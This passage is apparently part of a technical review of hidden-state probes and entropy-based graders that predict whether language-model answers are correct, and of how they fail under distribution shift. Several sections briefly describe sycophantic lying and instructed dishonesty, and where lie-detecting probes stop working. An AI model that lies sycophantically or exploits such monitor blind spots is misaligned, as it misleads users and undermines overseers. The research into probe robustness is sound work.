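An easier control is to compare answers only to questions of similar difficulty. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) did this with the five difficulty levels of the MATH dataset. For each of three models, a probe had a higher AUROC than the judge's probability of "yes" at all five levels, by 0.02 to 0.19. The probe's advantage therefore isn't confined to easy problems, but it could still come from detecting which problems within a level are hard for that particular model. The levels are the dataset's own labels, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the difficulty encoded in a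 model's hidden states differs systematically from human judgments.

### Programs that can be tested

Code suits this question because tests show whether a program works, apart from errors they miss. Campos and colleagues had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs for each problem. Each model then read each of its own programs and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the program was correct. The researchers compared how well several graders predicted whether a program passes its tests and whether the model's verdict on it is right.

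They tested two kinds of distribution shift. The first was between LiveCodeBench, which has competitive programming problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that involve calling software libraries. They trained on one and tested on the other, in both directions. The second was between programming languages. They trained on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested on programs in another of the three. No problem appeared in both training and test data, even in a different language.

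When tested on a new programming language, the graders predicted program correctness with pooled AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81, but AUROCs among answers to the same problem were only 0.58 to 0.64 for every grader and both models. The ordinary probe's pooled AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.79 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.86 to 0.69 for gpt-oss. The model's own probability of "Yes", which needs no training, stayed at 0.76 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.69 for gpt-oss. For gpt-oss, no trained grader was significantly better than this baseline after the shift.

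To find out how much of the graders' performance came from the problem itself, Campos and colleagues trained the same probe on hidden states from three positions. The first is the end of the prompt, when the model has processed the problem but has not written any code. The second is the end of the code, when it has written the program. The third is in the judging run, when it has also read the question about correctness. The table gives AUROC for program correctness.

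| Model and position | Same language: pooled | Within problem | New language: pooled | Within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, end of prompt | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Coder, end of code | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Coder, judging run | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss, end of prompt | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss, end of code | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
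| gpt-oss, judging run | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem has the same pooled AUROC in the same language as one given the finished program. The problem-only probe's within-problem AUROC should be exactly 0.5, and small numerical differences between runs probably explain the deviations from that value. For gpt-oss in a familiar language, the probes also detect a good deal about the individual program, and this is what they lose when the language changes.

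Because the graders' scores track problem difficulty, they predict fairly well whether a model will solve a problem. Campos and colleagues averaged each grader's scores over a problem's programs and used the average to predict whether at least half the programs would pass. In a new language, AUROC was 0.78 to 0.84 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.62 to 0.68 for gpt-oss. EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states of repeated answers differ, reached only 0.53 and 0.59. Difficulty also helps explain why predictions of program correctness carried over between benchmarks. For Qwen3-Coder, graders trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.58 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.59 to 0.69 for those trained on BigCodeBench itself.

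Two other studies of code used only within-problem comparisons. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. The best layer gave within-problem AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.82 across six models. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the layer on the same data. The probes had no consistent advantage over the models' confidence. One model's probe scored 0.842 against 0.838 for confidence, on just 19 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary code model, the probe scored 0.677 and confidence scored 0.703.

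Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, measured how often a direction in the hidden states picks the one correct program out of four for the same task. The best accuracy in earlier work was 41 to 63%, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing. They varied the prompt, the token position and the fitting method, and no combination was best on both benchmarks. They also trained on pairs of programs that differ only in a single bug, so that differences in style and variable names could not affect the probe. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction separated such pairs well but did not transfer to ranking the benchmark's own candidate programs.

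### Predicting whether a verdict is right

Both of Campos and colleagues' models were mediocre judges of whether programs worked. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of working programs they accepted and the share of failing programs they rejected, was 57 to 74%. A grader that could identify their wrong verdicts would therefore be valuable. The table gives pooled AUROC for identifying these wrong verdicts on LiveCodeBench (LCB) and BigCodeBench (BCB). Confidence is the probability the model assigned to its verdict. The last two rows use causal localization, the remedy that Campos and colleagues tested.

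| Grader | Qwen3-Coder: LCB | LCB to BCB | Same language | New language | gpt-oss: LCB | LCB to BCB | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.692 | 0.453 | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.779 | 0.572 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
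| Value probe | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

Qwen3-Coder's probe falls from 0.699 to 0.480, about chance, when moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, and both causal methods fall too. One likely reason is that the model's "Yes" is less reliable on BigCodeBench. Qwen3-Coder accepted 58% of its LiveCodeBench programs and 55% of all of them passed, but it accepted 72% of its BigCodeBench programs and only 40% of all of them passed. These figures and the balanced accuracies imply that a "Yes" was right about 76% of the time on LiveCodeBench and 46% on BigCodeBench, while a "No" was right about 74% of the time on both. A grader that learned on LiveCodeBench to trust a clear "Yes" would often be wrong on BigCodeBench.

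Judging without reasoning also put gpt-oss, a reasoning model, at a disadvantage. On a sample of 498 programs, letting it reason first raised its balanced accuracy from 62% to 68% but used about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

### Causal localization

An ordinary probe can use anything in the hidden state that correlates with correctness in the training data, including features that don't affect the model's answer. Causal localization restricts the probe to the part of the hidden state that controls the answer, in the hope that this part works the same way on new data.

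The idea of predicting correctness from the hidden states that control a model's computation comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, they asked Llama 3 8B whether an item's cost lay between two bounds. When they changed only the currency format, for example from dollars to lira, the AUROC of a probe at the end of the prompt fell from 0.96 to 0.63. The AUROC of counterfactual simulation, a method based on the hidden states that control the comparison, fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Counterfactual simulation gave the best results in eight of ten shifts across five tasks, and raised average AUROC by about 14% over earlier methods.

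Campos and colleagues adapted the approach to verdicts on code:

1. Take two programs that the model judges correctly, called the base and the source.
2. Run the model on both and record the hidden state at the last token of the judging prompt, just before the verdict.
3. Replace part of the base's hidden state with the same part of the source's, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.
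4. Over many such pairs, learn which part to replace so that the base run gives the source's verdict. If the two verdicts differ, the swap has to flip the base's verdict, and if they agree, it has to leave the verdict alone.
5. Keep that part fixed, and train a small probe on it alone.

The replaced part is a subspace, a small set of directions in the space of hidden states. The swap in step 3 is

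h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

where the columns of R are the directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1. Campos and colleagues used six. As a simplified example, suppose hidden states have three numbers and the subspace is just the first of them. If h_base = (2, 5, 1) and h_source = (−1, 3, 4), then h_new = (−1, 5, 1).

The probe in step 5, called the value probe, estimates from the six numbers whether the verdict is "Yes". The score for a verdict is how far this estimate lies from 0.5. Counterfactual simulation instead uses 16 extra runs per program. It copies the program's part of the hidden state into each run and measures how consistently the runs adopt the program's verdict. The value probe needs no extra runs.

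For Qwen3-Coder in a new programming language, the value probe scored 0.728 and the ordinary probe scored 0.668. Across language pairs, the value probe beat the best non-causal grader for each pair by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). The choice of directions mattered, since random subspaces of the same size scored 0.48 to 0.61. Counterfactual simulation did no better than the value probe, so the benefit came from finding the subspace and not from the extra runs. In Huang and colleagues' results, by contrast, value probes often did worse than counterfactual simulation and sometimes worse than an ordinary probe.

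For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative. When the target was program correctness instead of the verdict, causal localization gave no advantage for Qwen3-Coder, and the value probe was significantly worse than the best alternative for gpt-oss. Even where causal localization helped, it mainly identified problems on which the judge was unreliable. After the language shift, the ordinary probe and both causal methods all had a within-problem AUROC of about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts.

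### Why control over a verdict doesn't make it right

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well step 4 worked, as the share of swaps on new pairs that produce the intended verdict. In some layers of gpt-oss it was 91 to 95%, so the subspace controlled the verdict almost completely. Yet value probes on those layers had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 after the language shift, no better than with random subspaces. In two earlier layers, where only 54 to 64% of swaps succeeded, the AUROCs were 0.56 to 0.68.

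A wrong verdict can pass through the same subspace as a right one. If a judge firmly accepts a program with a subtle bug, its hidden state encodes a clear "Yes". Copying that state into other runs will make them output "Yes" too, and the value probe will give the verdict a high score. The method works only if the judge's wrong verdicts are less clearly encoded than its right ones. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that some hidden states in early layers strongly controlled the output but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not its final answer is right.

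Training a probe directly on correctness doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) took one correct and one incorrect answer to each question from four models and asked each model whether its answers were right. Lu then examined cases where the model's judgment was wrong, such as when a model gives 14 × 14 as 197 and endorses that answer. Lu fitted a direction only to correctness labels in one domain, either mathematics or questions about film actors, and tested it on the other. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected. Every question supplied one answer of each kind for training, so the direction could not have just learned which questions were hard. These are the cases in which a user most needs the probe to disagree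 with the model, but Lu selected confident conflicts, so the results don't show how common they are.

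## Why graders fail on new data

A probe can lose accuracy on new data for two reasons. The hidden states may still differ between right and wrong answers, but along a direction the probe doesn't use. In that case, a new probe trained on some labeled examples from the new data can tell them apart. Alternatively, right and wrong answers may produce the same kinds of hidden states. Then no probe can distinguish them, because a probe computes its score from the hidden state alone.

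### Telling moved information from missing information

Refitting the probe helps to tell the two cases apart:

1. Score the new data with the old probe.
2. Label a sample of the new data, train a probe of the same design on part of the sample, and test it on the rest.
3. With the same labels, train a classifier that sees only the text, such as its length, topic and wording.

If a probe refitted on the new data does much better than the old one, the hidden states already contained the information. For example, Ha and Vo's probe for everyday scenes was close to chance on reading comprehension exams, but a probe trained on the exams did much better. If the refitted probe also fails, the information may be missing, but the test can't prove it, because the probe may be too simple or the labels too few or too noisy.

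Step 3 guards against the opposite mistake, since a refitted probe can succeed by learning surface cues in the new dataset. Kazei (2026) ran this check in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, using probes on the hidden states at the end of the question. On PopQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was 25 percentage points more accurate than the best text classifier at predicting whether the answer would be correct. For Qwen3-1.7B the lead was only 4 points, so the hidden states added little to what could be predicted from the question's wording.

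Kazei also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another without refitting, using PopQA, TriviaQA and a new set of questions. Llama's probes kept 81% of their margin over always guessing the more common outcome. The transferred probes for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B did worse than that guess on average. Gemma's probes had done well when trained and tested on the same dataset, so they had probably learned features specific to each dataset. Qwen's probes had only a small advantage even before the transfer. A Qwen model more than twice as large had nearly the same small lead over the text classifiers on PopQA. Kazei thinks Llama's advantage most likely comes from a training stage that teaches it to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong.

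### Unfamiliar wording

A probe can learn the form of the sentences it was trained on. Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes ranked simple statements almost perfectly and negated ones almost exactly backwards. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that failures on negation come from the probe. They retrained their probes on altered statements before testing them on such statements, and a small neural network trained on negated statements separated true from false as well as one trained on the originals.

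Other alterations hurt even the refitted probes. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into an unusual word order, and translated them into French and Spanish by machine. They measured how unfamiliar the result was to the model by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is higher when a model finds a text less likely. It is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token 0.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC on the original text was between 0.75 and 0.98, depending on the dataset, and it fell on all four datasets as perplexity rose. AUROC fell about as fast for a linear probe as for the neural network, and faster for grading by the probability the model gave to "True" when asked. It fell about as steeply on questions the model answered correctly in their usual wording.

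Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the ten models tested, had the steepest decline, and Gemma 3 4B had almost none. Translation was a special case because it lowered AUROC sharply without raising perplexity.

Haller and colleagues conclude that how well a model internally separates true statements from false ones depends on how closely the statements resemble its training text. Some of the loss in accuracy may have a simpler cause, because a typo in a name can make a statement ambiguous and machine translation can change its meaning. In either case, labels for the altered text don't restore the original accuracy. Typos matter little for grading because models rarely make them, but translation could matter if a grader built on English answers is used in other languages.

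### Several directions for truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of information that moved. The researchers trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, each on one of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behavior. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and did well on the other four.

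The probes failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, the model answers a science question, then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise and prefers another answer. Switching to the user's answer counts as a lie. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as a lie.

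In the other direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. The training labels mark true statements as lies, so a probe that detected literal truth would learn to score true statements low and would fall below chance on ordinary data. The reversed labels may therefore explain the 0.28 as well as any change in the hidden states does. Sycophantic lying does not reverse the labels in this way.

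When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. So the information was present in every domain and could be extracted with a single direction, but training on one domain didn't find that direction. They propose that hidden states contain some truth directions shared by all domains, some shared by a few, and some specific to one. A probe trained on a single domain mixes these directions.

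To predict which probes would transfer, they compared the probes' weights:

similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / (√(w_A · Σ w_A) × √(w_B · Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of probes trained on the two domains, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data's hidden states. Suppose each hidden state consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances 9 and 1, and the probes' weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ordinary cosine similarity of the weights is 0, but the formula gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 because both probes give the higher-variance number the same weight. The formula's value is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, before the sigmoid.

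The measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. So probes with nearly orthogonal weights, like those Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found for their smaller datasets, may have more in common than their low cosine similarity implies. But calculating the measure requires a probe trained on the test domain, so a user without labels for that domain can't use it to predict transfer.

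Chat training appears to change where a model stores some of the information that the probes use. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

### Training on many datasets

If one general direction exists, varied training data should help a probe find it. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), using 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. Their probes combine signals from selected attention heads of Llama 2 7B. The table shows their average accuracy on eight datasets of short answers, summaries and sentence completions, where guessing gives 50%.

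| Training data | Linear probe | Fine-tuned model | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69% | 78% | 65% |
| The same, plus other datasets for the test task | 71% | 76% | 66% |
| The same, plus the test dataset itself | 79% | 85% | 69% |

The probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 82% on that dataset but 54% elsewhere. Training on 41 other datasets raised its accuracy elsewhere to 69%, which was better than asking the model. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples.

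A gap of 10 points remains between the second row and the last, and a change in where the internal states encode truth may not explain all of it. For many datasets, the right answers came from the dataset and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. A probe trained on these pairs can learn to recognize GPT-4's style. This may be why accuracy on XSum summaries rose from 64% to 90% once the training data included XSum. Stacey and colleagues avoided this problem by grading the model's own answers, but their probes still lost a good part of their score when trained on nine other datasets.

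### Errors the model repeats

New labels help less when the model repeats the same wrong answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in 15 further samples. For each dataset, they built one test set whose errors are all self-consistent and another whose errors all vary between samples, with equal numbers of errors in each. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B.

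| Grader | SciQ: varying errors | SciQ: self-consistent | TriviaQA: varying errors | TriviaQA: self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's probe | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

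Semantic entropy is close to chance on self-consistent errors because it measures disagreement between samples, and on these errors the samples agree. The probes' scores drop less. On SciQ, refitting the probe raises its AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.79, so some of the information is encoded differently across datasets. But the refitted probe still scores 0.13 lower on self-consistent errors than on varying ones, and this larger gap suggests that some information is missing from the internal states.

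Information missing from one model may be present in another. On the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of its score and the score from the answering model's own probe. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ, the model's own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors, and a probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874. Combining them scored 0.879, so the answering model's own states added almost nothing to the larger model's. A second model with only 3 billion parameters raised the score to between 0.836 and 0.845.

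Better models may not solve this problem. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer varying errors on SciQ, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the errors a grader has to find.

Tan and colleagues don't know what causes these errors, but suggest that common misconceptions in the training data could be one source. *Believe It or Not* (2025) shows that training models on synthetic documents containing false claims can change the models' beliefs, even when the documents are clearly labeled as false. The labels reduced this effect only for the most egregious claims. A model that has learned a falsehood this way may well process it much as it processes a fact, which would leave little difference for a probe to detect.

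### Whether the right answer is still inside

When a model gives a wrong answer, its hidden states might still contain the right one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested this on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from PopQA. When a model chose the wrong first token, they tried to use its middle layers to distinguish the right token from up to eight decoys, taken from answers to similar questions. For a question about someone's birthplace, the decoys were other people's birthplaces.

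A trained probe ranked the right token above every decoy in 27 to 31% of the failures, compared with 10 to 15% for a probe trained on random labels. Two other decoding methods succeeded in 23 to 43%, but all three methods agreed on only 10 to 16%. So the right answer was detectable in a minority of failures, and those failures varied by method.

The model also wasn't close to giving the right answer when that answer could be decoded from its hidden states. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final hidden state to give the right token as much support as it typically has when the model answers correctly. The model then chose that token in 83 to 92% of all failures. Among failures where the right token was about equally far behind before the edit, the edit worked less often if the token was decodable in the middle layers. Across all failures, the edit led to a correct full answer in only 31 to 38%.

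These figures don't measure how many errors a grader would miss, because a grader has an easier task. It only needs a sign that the given answer is wrong, and hidden states can show that a subject is unfamiliar without containing the right answer.

### Mistakes earlier in the context

When a model works in several steps, its input also includes its own earlier mistakes. Kim, In and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PAIR*, using Qwen2.5 7B on tasks that require software tools. They placed the same step after a correct history and after one containing an error. Probes trained on correct histories lost much of their AUROC when the history contained an error. Probes on attention patterns lost less, although they were weaker when the history was correct.

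Kim and colleagues then built a test in which the correct step breaks with the history. For example, if an agent has misread an exchange rate, converting a price at that rate fits the history but is wrong, and the agent should look the rate up again. On steps like these, all three hidden-state probes performed at or below chance, so they didn't tend to score the repairs higher than the steps that carried the error forward. The attention probe performed well above chance.

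Kim and colleagues conclude that hidden states encode whether a step fits the preceding text, not whether it is correct. The training data could also explain this result. The probes were trained on correct histories, where the steps that fit the preceding text are also the correct ones, so they had no examples from which to learn the difference. Refitting a hidden-state probe on histories with errors would help decide between these explanations.

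Their own grader does learn from such histories, in two stages. The first is an ordinary probe, trained on correct histories and then frozen. The second combines its score s with a list a of attention statistics:

final score = sigmoid(w · [a, s] + b)

Kim and colleagues fitted w and b on histories with and without errors. The resulting grader reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the ToolBench benchmark, compared with 0.77 for a probe on the last token. The labels don't have to cover every type of error. When they left one of four types out of the second stage's training data, AUROC on that type fell by at most 0.025, though two of the types had only 10 and 22 incorrect steps to test on.

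An ordinary conversation can have a similar effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions. They summarized how well it worked by a margin:

margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

They then replayed conversations that Gemma had not written. One was about whether an AI model is conscious, and in another the model ended up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for basic science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, so false answers to those questions scored higher overall. A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

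Lampinen and colleagues tried to keep the direction from merely tracking the answer the model was about to give. They included training examples where the prompt declares an "opposite day" and the expected answers are reversed, but the direction still flipped during the conversations. A user who checked the grader mid-conversation with standard factual questions would not notice the flip, because the grader still works on those.

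### Different kinds of reasoning error

A probe may catch some kinds of error and miss others, so its accuracy can change when the mix of errors does. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, examined this with Qwen3 reasoning models on hard mathematics problems. They restarted the model from many points in each wrong solution and counted how often it went on to reach the right answer. This gave three groups:

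- Capability gaps, where the model almost never succeeds, even from the start.
- Solutions lost at one step, such as a sign error, after which almost every continuation fails.
- Near misses, where the model could still succeed from a point late in the solution.

A probe trained on whether the final answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that used 11 features of the text. The probe was well calibrated overall, but with a cut-off of 0.5, it passed as correct 81% of the solutions lost at one step and 47% of the near misses. It missed capability gaps about as often as solutions lost at one step. Problem difficulty, solution length and similar factors explained part of the difference between the 81% and 47% rates. After controlling for them, 12.5 percentage points remained for the 8-billion-parameter model, but only 3.7 for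 the 4-billion-parameter model.

This resembles the result for self-consistent errors. After a fatal step, nearly every continuation is wrong, whereas a near miss leaves the outcome open, and the hidden states may reflect that uncertainty. The same probe with the same cut-off misses about 64 of 100 wrong solutions if half contain a fatal step and half are near misses, but about 74 if 80 contain a fatal step and 20 are near misses.

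The hidden states contain information about the kind of failure. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same layers to predict how often continuations succeed. It scored solutions lost at one step above near misses only 40% of the time, compared with 76% for the first probe. The probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the gap, but a probe trained on labels that record only the final answer evidently doesn't learn this distinction.

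Finding the fatal step was harder. In ten runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find it never beat a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through the solution. The internal states may lack the information, but the labels may also be too noisy to learn from, since each is based on only 4 to 16 continuations at every second step. Subhnil and colleagues consider noisy labels the bigger problem.

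### Belief and truth

These failures support the general objection that internal-state graders measure what a model believes, not what is true. A language model is trained to continue text, which doesn't require its hidden states to record whether a claim is true. Kazei points out that a model's states must encode a refusal, because refusing is the model's own decision, but need not encode correctness, which depends on how the answer compares with the world.

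The best tests are cases where the model believes something false, and they support the objection only in part. If a probe measured only confidence, it should be near chance on self-consistent errors, as semantic entropy is. Yet across the four models Tan and colleagues tested, probes trained on the same dataset reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors. This may be because a supervised probe learns from truth labels, so it can pick up signs that a model tends to be wrong about certain subjects even when it is confident. Each question in these tests has only one answer, so a probe can raise its AUROC just by recognizing questions the model is likely to get wrong. These signs depend on the kind of question, so they may not carry over to a new dataset.

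The word "belief" is also too vague to specify what a probe measures. Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating a decodable answer as something the model believes, because their three methods gave different results about which answers were decodable. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role cued by the conversation, in which case the hidden states would describe what is true for that role. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer after it hears the user's opinion. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all domains could detect this change, so it was using more than the stated answer. But its labels marked a change as dishonest even if the first answer was wrong, so this result concerns honesty rather than correctness.

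A grader can safely measure a model's belief on subjects the model knows well, because belief and truth mostly agree there. Measuring belief becomes a problem where the model has learned something false or accepted it from the context. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's knowledge limits how accurately any probe can detect errors. If a model's training data consistently gave the wrong population for Tiztoutine, a probe trained on labeled answers about other towns would probably not flag the figure as wrong. A census table would have the right number, and a second model trained on different text might also have it.

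## From scores on single answers to a score for a whole evaluation

The result of an evaluation is usually one number, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. A grader with a high AUROC can still estimate this number badly, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and not on their size. A grader that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones can still have an average score equal to the model's accuracy.

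### Averaging and thresholding

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average of the predicted probabilities:

estimated accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n) / n

If the grader is well calibrated on the new data, this average is right apart from sampling error. If not, the average is off by at most the expected calibration error, and by less when gaps in different bins cancel. The MATH probe that Zhang and colleagues applied to AIME had a calibration error of 0.28, so its average could have been wrong by as much as 28 percentage points. A probe that scores easy questions too high and hard ones too low could have the same calibration error and still give the right average.

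Researchers met this problem earlier with image classifiers, whose probabilities are often too high. In *MANO*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) show that accuracy estimates based on the usual probabilities worked on a set of images where the classifier was well calibrated but failed on another where it was not. They therefore convert the classifier's raw outputs differently when calibration looks poor. The resulting score rises with accuracy but does not give accuracy as a percentage.

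Instead of averaging the scores, one can count the answers that score above a threshold. A 2022 method called average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets the threshold on labeled data so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. For example, if a model gets 70% of the labeled questions right, the threshold is the score that 70% of its answers exceed. If only 55% of its answers to new questions exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 55%. The scores don't have to be probabilities, but a shift that lowers every score without making more answers wrong will also lower the estimate.

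### Errors on unseen benchmarks

*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) tested both approaches on ten mathematics and science benchmarks and nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Its grader uses output entropy instead of hidden states, so it also works through interfaces that return only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. The grader summarizes how entropy varies over a response in up to 17 statistics, such as the average and the maximum, and a small classifier uses these to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

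They trained graders on every possible group of one to four benchmarks, 385 groups in all, and estimated accuracy on the benchmarks left out. The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the models. Each of the first three columns shows the median over all groups of one size and several classifier designs. The last column shows the error for one pair chosen in advance, the easy GSM8K and the hard OlympiadBench.

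| Model | One benchmark | Two | Four | GSM8K and OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26 | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 21 | 16 | 13 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 | 19 | 16 | 15 |

The choice of training benchmarks mattered more than the choice of classifier. Across all nine models, the median error was 9 points after training on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, and 26 points after training on GPQA and LiveMathBench, which are both hard. Training worked best with groups of benchmarks on which the models answered 40 to 65% of questions correctly. Training only on hard questions gives a grader few examples of correct answers, so it has little basis for recognizing them on an easy benchmark.

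ATC did better than the trained classifier in most settings. Using only the maximum entropy of each response, ATC had a median error of 8 points over all training groups, compared with 13 for a random forest using ten entropy statistics. But ATC had errors of up to 20 points with some other statistics, and a user would have to know in advance which statistic to use.

The label-free estimate's average error of 8 points is the same as you would get from labeling only 25 random answers from the new benchmark, when about half of the model's answers are correct. The estimate is therefore most useful where even 25 labels are hard to get, or where someone wants to monitor hundreds of categories.

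Graders' errors in estimating accuracy on whole benchmarks were almost unrelated to their AUROC on single answers. Differences in AUROC explained only 0.5% of the variation in error for graders trained on GSM8K and OlympiadBench, and 10% for those trained on MATH and SciBench. Errors on single answers can cancel in the average, so even a grader near chance on single answers sometimes estimated accuracy well. A high AUROC on labeled data is little evidence that a grader's accuracy estimates will be good.

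A trained estimator should also beat the assumption that a model will do about as well on a new task as on the old ones. Wang, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data*, compared this baseline with estimators that predict a model's F1 score on a new task from the likelihoods of its outputs. Across five models and 13 tasks, their best estimator was off by 4.7 points on average, compared with 6.7 points when the average score on the training tasks was used as the prediction and 5.1 points when 32 examples were labeled. ATC was off by 40 points, perhaps because these tasks differed more in format than those in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's benchmarks, which all ask for worked solutions with a final answer.

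With GSM8K and OlympiadBench as training data, the estimates in *Entropy Sentinel* for different benchmarks correlated with the true accuracies at 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model. The assumption that nothing changes can't explain this result, because it gives every benchmark the same estimate, and a constant doesn't correlate with the true accuracies.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also tested open-ended conversations, where they predicted GPT-5.4 mini's ratings instead of correctness. They trained on ten categories of user requests and predicted the average rating in the eleventh. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.79 to 0.91 for four of the nine models and −0.22 to 0.54 for the other five. A high correlation on the benchmarks did not predict a high one on conversations. Ministral 3 3B's was 0.98 on the benchmarks and −0.22 on conversations. They subtracted the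 training categories' average from each prediction, so these results show which categories a model handles worst, but not its average rating.

### Following a model through training

Tracking a model during training involves a different shift, because the model changes while the questions stay the same. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, using OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Their probes use the model's hidden states for the question to predict what share of sampled answers would be correct, so the model doesn't have to write any.

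A linear probe had an average AUROC of only 0.58 over six benchmarks, while a small transformer probe that takes in the hidden states of all 32 layers reached 0.79. The transformer also transferred well to later checkpoints. When trained on the checkpoint at 200,000 steps, it scored 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the last one, more than a million steps later. It reduced the time to evaluate a checkpoint from 47 minutes to about 3, but preparing it took 8.4 hours, so the method saves time only after about 12 evaluations.

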